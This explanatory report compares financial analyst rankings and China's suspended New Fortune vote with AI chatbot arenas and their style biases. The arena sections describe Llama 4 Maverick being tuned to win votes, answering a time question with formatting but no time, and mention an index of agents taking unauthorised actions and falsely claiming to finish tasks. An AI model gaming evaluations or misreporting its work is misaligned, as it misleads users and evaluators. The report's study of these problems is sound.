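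Fang and Yasuda then considered what caused the gap. The winners' lead was nearly the same size before and after the vote, whereas it should have vanished afterwards if they had just been lucky. Their gains also didn't reverse, as they should have if the winners' fame had pushed prices up temporarily. The lead survived Regulation FD, which restricted private disclosures in 2000 and should have shrunk the lead if it came from better access to company managers. The researchers concluded that skill explains at least part of the gap, but that fame and access may also play a role.

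Part of the disagreement with Emery and Li comes from how each study measured success. Emery and Li calculated an information ratio for each analyst, which divides the average daily gain over the industry by the standard deviation of those gains. An analyst who beats the industry by 0.04% a day, with a standard deviation of 2%, scores about 0.32 over 250 trading days. One who beats it by 0.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, scores about 0.63, although the average gain is half as large. Fang and Yasuda object that this penalizes good but volatile picks. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure clients' profits, but steady gains are better evidence of skill than a few big ones.

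The studies also cover different years and treat timing differently, and even small changes can affect the results. *Anatomy of the Financial Analyst Rankings*, an earlier version of Emery and Li's work, covers 1994 to 2001 and found that poll winners' later earnings forecasts were modestly but significantly more accurate. This difference disappeared in the final version. Both versions found that poll winners' recommendations were no better.

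Skill may also matter more for entering a poll than for staying in it. Gresse et al. studied 15 years of European polls in *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings* and found that analysts needed good recommendations to be ranked for the first time, but that the quality of their recommendations was irrelevant to whether they were re-elected. The size of the analyst's employer was the strongest influence on recognition. In Fang and Yasuda's American data, 94% of analysts in first or second place were still ranked a year later.

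Some stock-picking skill seems to last. Kellogg Insight's *Bucks not a matter of luck* describes research in which analysts whose recommendations had been profitable tended to stay ahead and poor performers tended to stay behind. Past returns are therefore some evidence of skill, but a single year of returns is also very noisy.

### Four rankings compared

Kucheev and colleagues tested the poll, both StarMine rankings and the Journal's ranking on the same data. The published version of their study covers 172,525 recommendation changes between January 2002 and October 2014. For each ranking, they built a portfolio that bought the shares that ranking's winners recommended and bet against those they rated as sells. It held each position for up to a year, starting only after the recommendation was public. The table gives the monthly returns for 2003 to 2014, adjusted for market movements and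 other common influences but before trading costs.

| Ranking | Basis | Return in the year after the ranking | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMine Top Earnings Estimators | Accuracy and timing of earnings forecasts | 0.97% | no significant change |
| The Wall Street Journal | One-day returns | 0.63% | down 1.48 points |
| StarMine Top Stock Pickers | Returns on a simulated portfolio | 0.54% | down 1.37 points |
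| Institutional Investor poll | Investors' votes | 0.14% | down 0.26 points |
| Analysts in none of the rankings | None | 0.47% | no significant change |

Winners in the two rankings based on returns clearly regressed to the mean. They had earned about 2% a month in the year before, and most of that lead disappeared. First-placed analysts fell even further, by 2.67 points in the Journal's ranking and 1.61 in StarMine's, as we would expect if luck contributed most to the most extreme scores.

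The Top Earnings Estimators earned 0.97% a month after they were ranked, significantly more than analysts in none of the rankings. This is better evidence of their skill than the steadiness of their returns. StarMine did not choose them for their returns, so there was no reason to expect that they had just had an unusually lucky year in the stock market and would fall back from it. Their advantage came from their sell ratings, while their buy ratings were no better than other analysts'. An analyst who correctly expects weak earnings may be good at spotting a share that is about to fall.

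Poll winners did significantly worse than unranked analysts, which seems to contradict Fang and Yasuda. The holding period may explain much of the difference. In their 2015 working paper, Kucheev and colleagues held shares for 30 days, as Fang and Yasuda had, and counted "hold" ratings as sells. In that test, poll winners did better than unranked analysts, and the Journal's winners did best. Poll winners' advice may therefore be useful for a few weeks but not for a year. The researchers preferred the longer period because some of the 30-day portfolios held fewer than ten sell-rated shares on average, too few for a reliable result.

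The earnings forecasters' lead is also somewhat fragile. Many analysts appeared in more than one ranking, and when the researchers removed them, the gap between StarMine's two groups was no longer significant. When they applied several such restrictions together, none of the differences between the rankings was significant. It's therefore safer to say that returns-based rankings overstated their winners' skill than that StarMine's earnings ranking found the best stock-pickers.

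The Journal's ranking also had more turnover than the poll. Over the period studied, 15% of all analysts appeared in the Journal's ranking at least once, but only 7% appeared in the poll. Refinitiv (2019) presented higher turnover as an advantage of StarMine, noting that one analyst can stay at the top of a poll for years. Staying there that long may reflect an entrenched reputation, as the European study suggests, but a ranking that mostly rewarded luck would also have constant change at the top.

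Unlike a formula, voters can in principle correct for luck, because they have read the analyst's reasoning. Klement's *Stars are treated differently* summarises a newer study by Gil Ahroni and colleagues in which poll voters rewarded high-quality forecasts that made money for investors. Klement adds that voters who rewarded only outperformance might promote people who had merely been lucky.

### Where the scores are used now

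The Journal's ranking appears to have ended soon after its 21st edition in May 2013, in which Morningstar (2013) had 13 winners. Refinitiv was still giving StarMine awards in many countries in 2021. Banks now seem to emphasize votes more. Bank of America's page of research awards, updated in June 2026, lists only results from Extel polls.

StarMine's scores have lasted better as a tool for combining forecasts, which was the founder's original idea. StarMine now belongs to LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, and produces a combined forecast for each company, called a SmartEstimate, by discarding old forecasts and giving more weight to recent ones from analysts with good records. According to LSEG's *StarMine quantitative analytics brochure*, when the SmartEstimate differs from the consensus by at least 2%, it correctly predicts whether earnings will be above or below the consensus over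 70% of the time. This is the seller's own figure, and it would be more informative alongside the share of companies that beat the consensus anyway.

Fidelity's *LSEG StarMine* describes another use of accuracy scores, on the American broker's website for private investors. StarMine scores research firms on how well their recommendations in each sector have done over the past 24 months. It then combines the firms' current ratings of a share, giving more weight to firms with better records and to any rating, such as "sell", that a firm rarely issues. A lucky firm still gets too much weight, but the other firms' ratings dilute its errors, whereas an award may go entirely to the luckiest analyst.

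Newer rankings described as "data-driven" may not measure accuracy. In May 2026 Substantive Research, a company that analyses the pricing of investment research, announced analyst rankings built from data that its buy-side clients already supply. It planned to send clients the first rankings in November. According to the company's *Benchmarking Analyst Quality In An AI-Driven Research Market* (2026), the rankings should reflect analysts' "true value and impact", including how far their work reaches into clients' investment decisions. The announcement gives no formula and doesn't mention forecast accuracy. The rankings therefore seem closer to a broker vote than to StarMine's scores, although records of what clients use may be harder to influence than a ballot.

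Demand for such measures may grow. In Substantive Research's survey, 70% of large asset managers expected that AI would produce routine company coverage as standard and that payments would increasingly go towards access to top analysts.

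## What changed when the vote was suspended: New Fortune in China

In September 2018, 30 Chinese brokerages withdrew from the country's biggest analyst poll, and the organiser called off that year's vote. Analysts kept publishing earnings forecasts and companies kept reporting profits, so researchers could compare the two to test whether forecasts improve when nobody is voting on the forecasters. Their findings conflict, but somewhat more of the evidence suggests that forecasts became more accurate.

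### The contest and its prize

New Fortune, a financial magazine, started its Best Analyst contest in 2003 as a Chinese counterpart to the Institutional Investor poll. *Stale Information in the Spotlight* (Chen and Lu, 2020) describes how it worked between 2005 and 2014. Brokerages put forward their analysts, and fund managers and research directors at investment firms ranked their top five in each of about 30 industries. Voters judged the past year's reports without explicit guidelines. New Fortune weighted each vote by the rank the analyst received and the size of the voter's fund. In most industries, the top five won trophies and a place on the magazine's front page, and the next two were named finalists. In 2014, about 2,700 people voted, and more than 1,500 analysts competed, half of all those registered in China.

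An ordinary analyst with five years' experience earned about $75,000 a year, while one on New Fortune's list could earn $1 million or more, according to Bloomberg's *Scandal-Plagued Analyst Contest Halted as China Cracks Down*. Many brokerages tied pay directly to the ranking. Some winners would have earned more than their colleagues anyway, so the title itself was worth less than this gap. Still, the reward looks much larger than the 61% pay gap at the American bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied.

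The title also moved share prices. Chen and Lu compared narrow winners with analysts who had just missed the award, much as Jung and colleagues did in America. In the two trading days after the announcement, shares the narrow winners already recommended returned 0.66 percentage points more than those recommended by the near-winners. The gap disappeared within weeks, which suggests investors were reacting to the publicity. Some investors may also have known the result early. New Fortune privately told finalists about their status a week before the ceremony, and shares recommended by analysts who had only just become finalists had unusually high returns that week.

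### Canvassing, a video and a suspension

With so much at stake, some analysts went well beyond the open requests for votes that American banks make. Bribes and other misconduct had caused several scandals in the contest, and in 2018 New Fortune sharply reminded entrants to behave. More than 1,500 analysts from 43 brokerages were due to compete that year, with about 1,600 institutional investors, who together managed 70 trillion yuan ($10 trillion), voting between 18 and 27 September.

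Then a video of a brokerage's staff at a raucous dinner with a client went viral. A man and a woman appeared to hug and kiss, and a couple of men lifted their shirts. Founder Securities suspended two analysts that Tuesday, saying the video and photos had done "severe damage" to its reputation. By Friday, 30 brokerages had left the contest. The Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, said the brokerages wanted to protect the industry's reputation, but people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that the authorities had pressured them. New Fortune then announced on the social network Weibo that it was suspending the vote.

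The association circulated draft rules for future contests in March 2019. Bloomberg's *China Steps Up Clampdown on Analyst Rankings After Scandals* (2019) reports that they would have barred brokerages from linking pay to investor rankings and analysts from asking for votes by email, Weibo or WeChat. Under the draft, analysts could enter only through their employers, which would have to select people with "high ethical standards".

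The association issued its new rules on 8 October 2019 and signed a pact on fair competition with eight organisers of such contests. According to Yicai Global, New Fortune began accepting entries again later that month. It promised to hire auditors, ban rule-breakers for up to three years and permanently disqualify anyone guilty of corruption. It also promised more quantitative criteria, which could mean anything from measuring forecast errors to counting published reports.

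### Why the suspension is a natural experiment

Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of winning, but provides little evidence about the effect of competing for votes. An analyst who comes third and one who comes fourth have both spent the year trying to please voters. If this makes their forecasts too optimistic, it affects both analysts and doesn't show up in the comparison.

The suspension offered a way to measure this effect. It removed a public approval signal from many analysts at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular analyst's accuracy. The outcome signal stayed in place, since anyone could still check a forecast against reported profits. Economists call this a natural experiment because events created roughly the comparison a researcher would have wanted.

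Comparing forecasts before and after the suspension isn't enough, because profits may simply have become easier or harder to predict. Researchers therefore also look at a group that the suspension affected less and subtract its change over the same period:

effect = change among affected analysts − change among other analysts

Suppose the affected analysts' forecasts were 30% too high before the suspension and 24% too high afterwards, while other analysts' forecasts went from 28% to 27% too high. The affected group improved by 6 percentage points and the others by 1, so the estimated effect of the suspension is a 5-point fall in optimism. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the contest had gone ahead.

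### Did forecasts improve without the vote?

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Star Analysts’ Voting in Emerging Market*, found that analysts' earnings forecasts became less optimistic and their errors shrank after the suspension. The effect was stronger among analysts at small brokerages and those with less experience as stars. These analysts probably had the most to gain from extra votes and were least able to ignore a fund manager's wishes. When the contest returned, the effects reversed.

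The researchers attribute the earlier optimism to pressure from the voters. They conclude that fund managers had used their votes to serve their own interests, and that analysts responded with biased reports and extra services. A fund that owns a share gains if other investors become keener to buy it, and loses if an analyst publishes doubts about the company's profits. Fund managers may therefore prefer a forecast that is too high, even if they know it is wrong.

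Analysts also made fewer joint company visits with managers of small funds but continued to visit companies alone. If they had been working less because there was no prize to compete for, their solo visits should have fallen too. They seem instead to have dropped a service they had been providing to win votes.

Xiong, Ouyang and Ge, in *Do Suppliers Care About Analyst Forecasts When Extending Trade Credit?*, compared companies followed mainly by analysts who had signed up for the 2018 contest with other companies. They also found that forecasts for the first group became more accurate after the suspension. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell these companies' shares narrowed, which tends to happen when traders worry less that someone else knows more than they do. Suppliers also gave the companies more trade credit, which means letting them pay for goods later.

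The suppliers' response is useful evidence because they had no votes to give and risked their own money. The response was stronger for companies whose profits were hard to forecast and for those followed by more competent analysts. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the contest had been distracting analysts from their work. Pressure from fund managers could also have affected forecasts, but in a different way. Distraction should cause larger errors in both directions, whereas pressure from fund managers who own the shares should mainly make forecasts too high. The fall in optimism that Guo and colleagues found suggests that pressure was at least part of the cause.

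But Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Analyst Performance and Star Analyst Selection*, found that analysts became more optimistic and less diligent during the same suspension. When the reformed contest started, optimism fell and diligence rose. They argue that the contest did more good than harm because it gave analysts a reason to work hard, and that the right response to its problems was to improve it.

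Liu and Zhou's result for stock ratings is less favourable to the contest. Ratings became more effective after the suspension and improved again after the restart. They attribute the second improvement to better rules and renewed incentives. But because ratings improved both times, they may have been getting better for some other reason.

The disagreement over optimism may partly depend on the comparison group. For example, if company profits were disappointing, the affected analysts' forecasts might go from 30% to 33% too high, while other analysts' went from 28% to 36%. Optimism would have risen across the profession, but a difference-in-differences estimate would still show that the suspension reduced the affected analysts' optimism by 5 points. Two studies could therefore report opposite changes in optimism without either miscalculating. This may not explain Liu and Zhou's result, however,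 because difference-in-differences was only one of the methods they used.

The evidence on accuracy is slightly stronger than the evidence on optimism, because Guo and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues agree that accuracy improved. But their results are not independent replications, since both rely on the same suspension in the same country. If something else affected contest entrants in late 2018, it could have biased both results.

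An improvement in forecasts could come from the scandal itself as well as from the suspension of the vote. Difference-in-differences removes influences that affect both groups equally, but the video embarrassed contest entrants in particular. Their employers may have supervised them more closely, and the analysts may have become more careful about what they published. Regulators had also been fining market manipulators and arresting financial executives over the previous year, so the analysts may have feared punishment.

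The suspension also left analysts with some reasons to please fund managers. Fund managers could still decide which brokerages got their business, and New Fortune had rivals such as the Crystal Ball and Golden Bull contests. By March 2019, the association was drafting rules for future contests, so analysts had reason to expect another vote. Permanently abolishing votes might therefore have a larger effect than suspending them for about a year.

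The Chinese market also differed from the American one. Chen and Lu note that private investors held more than 42% of the value of Chinese shares in 2014, far more than in the United States. They also note that short selling, a way to profit from falling prices, was restricted in the years they studied. When investors can't easily profit from bad news, they have less reason to reward an analyst who finds it. Fund managers elsewhere may therefore put less pressure on analysts to be optimistic.

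Winning itself had a different effect in China than in America, where Jung and colleagues found that new All-Stars became more optimistic and less accurate. Chen and Lu found that Chinese analysts who narrowly became finalists later issued more accurate and less biased forecasts than those who narrowly missed out, but only for companies whose shares the analyst's own brokerage had not helped sell to investors. Brokerages also gave these finalists larger teams and more accurate colleagues, which may explain the improvement. This fits with Guo and colleagues' results, because competing for votes can make everyone's forecasts worse while the resources that come with success make some analysts' forecasts better.

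### What happened when analysts could no longer ask for votes

The 2019 rules kept the vote but stopped analysts from soliciting votes, which allows a different test. *Analyzing the Analysts*, a working paper by Wang, Chang and Wan (2023), found that affected brokerages then spent less on business entertainment. Their analysts visited the companies they covered more often and produced more high-quality reports on whole industries.

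These changes happened mainly during voting, so analysts were probably still trying to win votes. With canvassing banned, they seem to have put more effort into work that clients could see and value. American voters also ranked industry knowledge first, so better industry reports were a sensible way to compete.

However, the researchers found no similar increase in high-quality reports on individual companies. Earnings forecasts usually appear in those reports, so the rules may have made the contest a better measure of service without improving forecast accuracy much. This makes sense if fund managers continued to vote for what they found useful, because a ban on canvassing removes some of the rewards for persuasion but doesn't require voters to check last year's forecasts.

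### The contest in 2026

Two separate analyst contests now have ties to the New Fortune name. On 2 December 2026, an organiser using the name published the winners of the 24th New Fortune Best Analyst contest. Within two days, six brokerages had publicly denied entering, according to *未参加“新财富”评选却上榜 6家券商发澄清声明* (2026), a news report on the financial website Eastmoney (东方财富网). One of them was Founder Securities, which had suspended two analysts over the 2018 video. Founder and China Merchants Securities demanded that the organiser remove their analysts from the list and reserved the right to sue.

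东方财富网's *多家券商发澄清声明：未参加“新财富”最佳分析师评选* (2026) reports that more brokerages had objected by 5 December, citing a 2026 version of the association's rules on outside contests. An industry insider said that this organiser was not the New Fortune brand owned by the newspaper Securities Times, and that outsiders could easily confuse the two. The best-analyst title still has value outside the industry because several local governments have accepted it since 2011 as one way to qualify as "high-level talent".

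New Fortune magazine runs the Best Analyst contest of the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). In September 2026, the newspaper announced that research and sales teams from nearly 50 brokerages had entered and that more than 1,000 institutions had applied to vote. The organisers publish a list of approved institutions for comment before the vote closes, and each voter gets a personal account. Voters can read analysts' work on a separate website, open to anyone who registers under their real name.

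## What public votes reward in AI models: the chatbot arenas

Arena is the closest thing AI has to an analyst poll. It started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. Fund managers know which analysts they are voting for and may owe them a favour, whereas Arena's voters see two unnamed answers. They therefore can't reward a famous name or a well-run conference, though they can still reward an answer for how it looks.

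### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a request, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". Arena reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reports more than 240,000 votes from the site's first several months.

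Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, to enter the ranking. Some models appear in more contests than others, so Arena reweights the votes to stop this from affecting the scores. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst places it could hold given the margins of error.

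Voters can be biased even when the models' names are hidden. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects from the votes and removes them from the scores, as it already did with style.

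### Removing the pull of style

Arena introduced its style correction in 2024, when some small models were ranking surprisingly high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the voting formula as if it were another competitor with a strength of its own. With one style feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

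where a and b are the models' strengths, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the pull of style on voters. For length, d is the difference in length divided by the combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

The votes determine g, which is positive if models win more often when their answers are unusually long. Suppose g is 1 and A wins 60% of its contests with B, with answers of 600 tokens to B's 400. Then d is 0.2, and the formula implies that A would win only about 55% if the answers were equally long. The corrected ranking uses a and b without the style term.

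Li and colleagues corrected for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

The correction can't show whether voters prefer longer answers for the length itself or because longer answers are more complete. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that shows its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. In such cases, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for quality.

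### What wins votes in the French arena

The most detailed evidence on style comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. It measured only the text that voters could see when they voted.

The table shows how much each feature raised an answer's odds of winning when that answer had more of it than its rival. Each figure is for a gap of one standard deviation of the difference between paired answers. The first column of figures covers formatting alone. The second also accounts for length and language, using about 127,000 votes.

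| Feature | Formatting only | All features together |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 6.6% | no significant link |
| Emoji | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | no significant link | 2.4% |
| Length | not included | 8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | not included | 16.8% |

These effects are modest for a single vote. If two models are evenly matched, a 19% increase in one model's odds of winning raises its share of the votes from 50% to about 54%. But that adds about 30 points to its Elo score, which can move it up many places in a crowded ranking.

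Variety of vocabulary is the share of different words in each stretch of 50, so an answer with 40 different words in a typical stretch scores 0.8. Long and short answers score about the same, but greater variety raised the odds of winning by 16.5% among answers of above-median length and by 4.5% among shorter ones. The link with winning held when the researchers removed common function words or likely proper names. Voters may like varied writing, or they may like specific answers, which use more technical terms. Readability formulas were weak predictors of which answer would win.

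Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. With all features included, it raised the odds by 15.8% when voters had sent one message and by 3.1% when they had sent more. For vocabulary, the figures were 16.2% and 13.7%. Voters may rely on bold text when they have little else to judge by, but they also choose when to continue a conversation, so short and long conversations may differ in other ways.

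Much of the apparent preference for bold text came from differences between models. The researchers found an effect of 29.1% when they ignored which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% when they accounted for it. Models that used more formatting generally had higher ratings, which could mean that formatting earns votes or that better models format more.

### Does the correction make the ranking more accurate?

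Correcting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's own website applies a simpler correction by default. In July 2026, the site ranked GPT-5.3 first with that correction and 47th without it.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that removing the effect of style brings the ranking closer to those from seven tests of what models can do, as it should if style were simply a bias. They measured closeness with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

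| Test | Raw votes | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure (38 models) | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions (32 models) | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven tests, and the full correction lowered it on six. None of the changes was statistically significant, so the correction may be harmless, but there is no evidence that it makes the ranking more accurate. Good models may write well-organised answers, in which case the correction removes information about quality. The comparison excludes some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3, which the Epoch index had not scored under a matching name.

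An experiment could settle the question by showing voters the same text with and without formatting. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. This seems right, since a developer whose model drops 30 places after the correction learns that its score depends heavily on presentation, even if nobody knows how much of that presentation was useful.

### Looks against correctness

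*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI model to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy affected votes more than any other feature, mainly because voters rejected bad answers. An answer scoring 7 should beat an otherwise identical one scoring 3 about 73% of the time.

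Accuracy mattered less near the top of the scale. An answer scoring 10 should beat one scoring 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival should win 60% of the time. A developer with a fairly accurate model could therefore gain more votes by lengthening its answers than by correcting its remaining errors.

Mathematics provides a more direct check because many questions have a single right answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models to mark answers to Arena's mathematics questions and kept the 2,143 cases in which the markers agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. Some of the wrong answers they picked were to problems they could have checked with a calculator, involving discounts, taxes and square roots. When both answers were right, voters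 still chose a winner 56% of the time, so something other than correctness must have decided those votes.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing appearance directly with correctness. Users provide a dataset and a question, and two models each write a full report with figures and tables. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Most users also gave reasons for their votes. About 61% of the votes with reasons cited completeness, 49% accuracy and 32% better charts. Reports with more figures did better even after the researchers accounted for the model, the length of the report and how long the analysis took.

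The researchers then gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures while the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs and the one with better figures in the rest. The three judges chose the more correct report in 78.4%, 67.6% and 78.4% of them.

Voters chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 pairs. With so few pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so voters may have had no real preference for the better-looking report. The judges' record is also less impressive than it looks, because the same judges decided which report was more correct. In one pair, they preferred a report that didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. A user without statistical training could easily miss that, but would notice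 a clearer chart. The result gives some reason to think voters often fail to reward correctness when a better-looking answer is available, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Tuning a model for the arena

A high arena ranking became valuable enough for developers to try to influence their rankings. By April 2025, investors were using arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

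That month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in the arena in a different version from the one Meta had released for download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

According to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, the tuned model answered "what time is it?" with a series of bulleted options, bold text and emoji, but never gave the time. Surge also says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 arena votes it checked. Surge has a commercial reason to criticize free votes, and its figure is hard to reconcile with the 74% success rate on mathematics. Still, the answer it describes shows how a model can fail to answer a simple question when its developer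 pursues features that win votes without asking why they win.

### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also try several versions of a model and keep the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unnamed versions in the arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models in the arena.

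The leading companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

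Arena data helps a developer prepare for future voters. For example, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the value of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from the arena. An AI judge then compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 arena-style questions. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the arena data hadn't made them more knowledgeable.

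LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It pointed out that the training experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it didn't measure a gain in the arena itself.

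The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains by choosing the best of many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulations was arbitrary, and that the real gain was around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure of an 11-point gain. The best of 50 equal entries should score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies random errors with a standard deviation of about 5 points. With fewer votes, the errors are larger. Cohere's two identical entries had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11. With errors that large, the best of 27 equal entries would gain about 20 points. Either way, the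 gain disappears as new votes come in, as Arena says.

But new votes don't remove the gain if the versions really differ. Cohere entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Arena considers finding the better version a benefit of testing. It argues that companies test many versions anyway, so it is better to let the public influence the choice. That is a good argument if voters prefer the more useful version. But if they prefer a version for its bold text, testing 27 versions is a mild form of training on votes, and collecting more votes only confirms the choice.

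### What Arena has changed

Arena now has stricter rules on which models it ranks. A model must be available to the public or become available within two weeks of its score. A developer that enters a model before release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical one, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. These rules address the Llama 4 case. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of Arena's policy, already included them.

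If a developer has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, while its official list named only 47.

Developers can still test several versions in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena still gives developers conversation data from these tests. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, limited the shared sample to 20% of the votes, but the current policy gives no figure.

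Arena now also ranks models without asking for votes. In June 2026 it introduced a ranking of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. The ranking uses signs of success and failure in real sessions, including file downloads and repeated attempts. In October it added an index of failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. These measures are closer to outcome signals than votes are, although some depend on an AI judge.

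One of Arena's scores originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site also launched a ranking in July that uses reward models trained on millions of its votes. This ranking can assess a model without waiting for visitors to vote, but it will reflect the preferences of the visitors who cast the original votes.

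### The case for arenas

Despite these problems, arenas measure things that other tests miss. Someone who asks for a condolence letter or a beginner's explanation is often the best judge of whether the answer helped, just as clients are often the best judges of an analyst's service. Arena's voters also don't know which company their votes help, so they have less reason than fund managers to be biased.

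Arena's questions come from people who want answers, and new ones arrive every day. Developers may train on the questions in a fixed test, deliberately or by accident, which makes its scores less meaningful. Arena's questions are harder to anticipate, although some repeat, and visitors have asked how many r's are in "strawberry" at least 205 times.

Votes also agree fairly well with independent tests. In the French data, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch index, even though nobody checked the answers before counting the votes. Many individual mistakes cancel out across thousands of votes. Voters' shared liking for bold text remains, but it evidently isn't strong enough to outweigh real differences between models.

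The overall ranking depends on who visits and what they ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues found that about 30% of requests in Arena's 2025 data concerned programming and AI. More than a thousand were just a greeting such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner in 79% of those contests, which must have added a lot of noise. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. Someone choosing a model for that work would have done better to look at the votes in that category.

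### Voters are becoming harder to please

Votes for the better of two answers appear to be more reliable over time than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It considered only contests between models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that companies had promised not to update.

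For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, the year with the most data, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Voters still agreed about which answer was better but were less likely to find either acceptable.

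The researchers found the same trend in easy English requests and in all seven of the most common languages, which suggests that harder questions alone don't explain the rise. A change in voters alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because the trend also appeared among people who kept voting, identified by their network addresses, at 1.90 points a month. People who started voting later were harsher from their first votes. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised everyone's expectations. Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes barely increased, from 19.4% to 20.6%, although the average model in August 2024 would have beaten the average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time.

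A company that sees its ratings fall may therefore wrongly conclude that its model has got worse. Developers who train on old and new ratings together face a similar problem, because voters meant something different by "bad" in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a few unchanged models in the arena as a reference. They estimated the monthly drift from other models' contests and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

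### What an average hides

A single ranking also combines the votes of people with different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much tastes vary among Arena's voters. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% would rather have the same answer without one. Another 46% figure applies to voters who dislike emoji, while 9% prefer shorter answers. About 16% seem to give no weight to accuracy as scored by the AI judge, though some of them may have disagreed with the judge.

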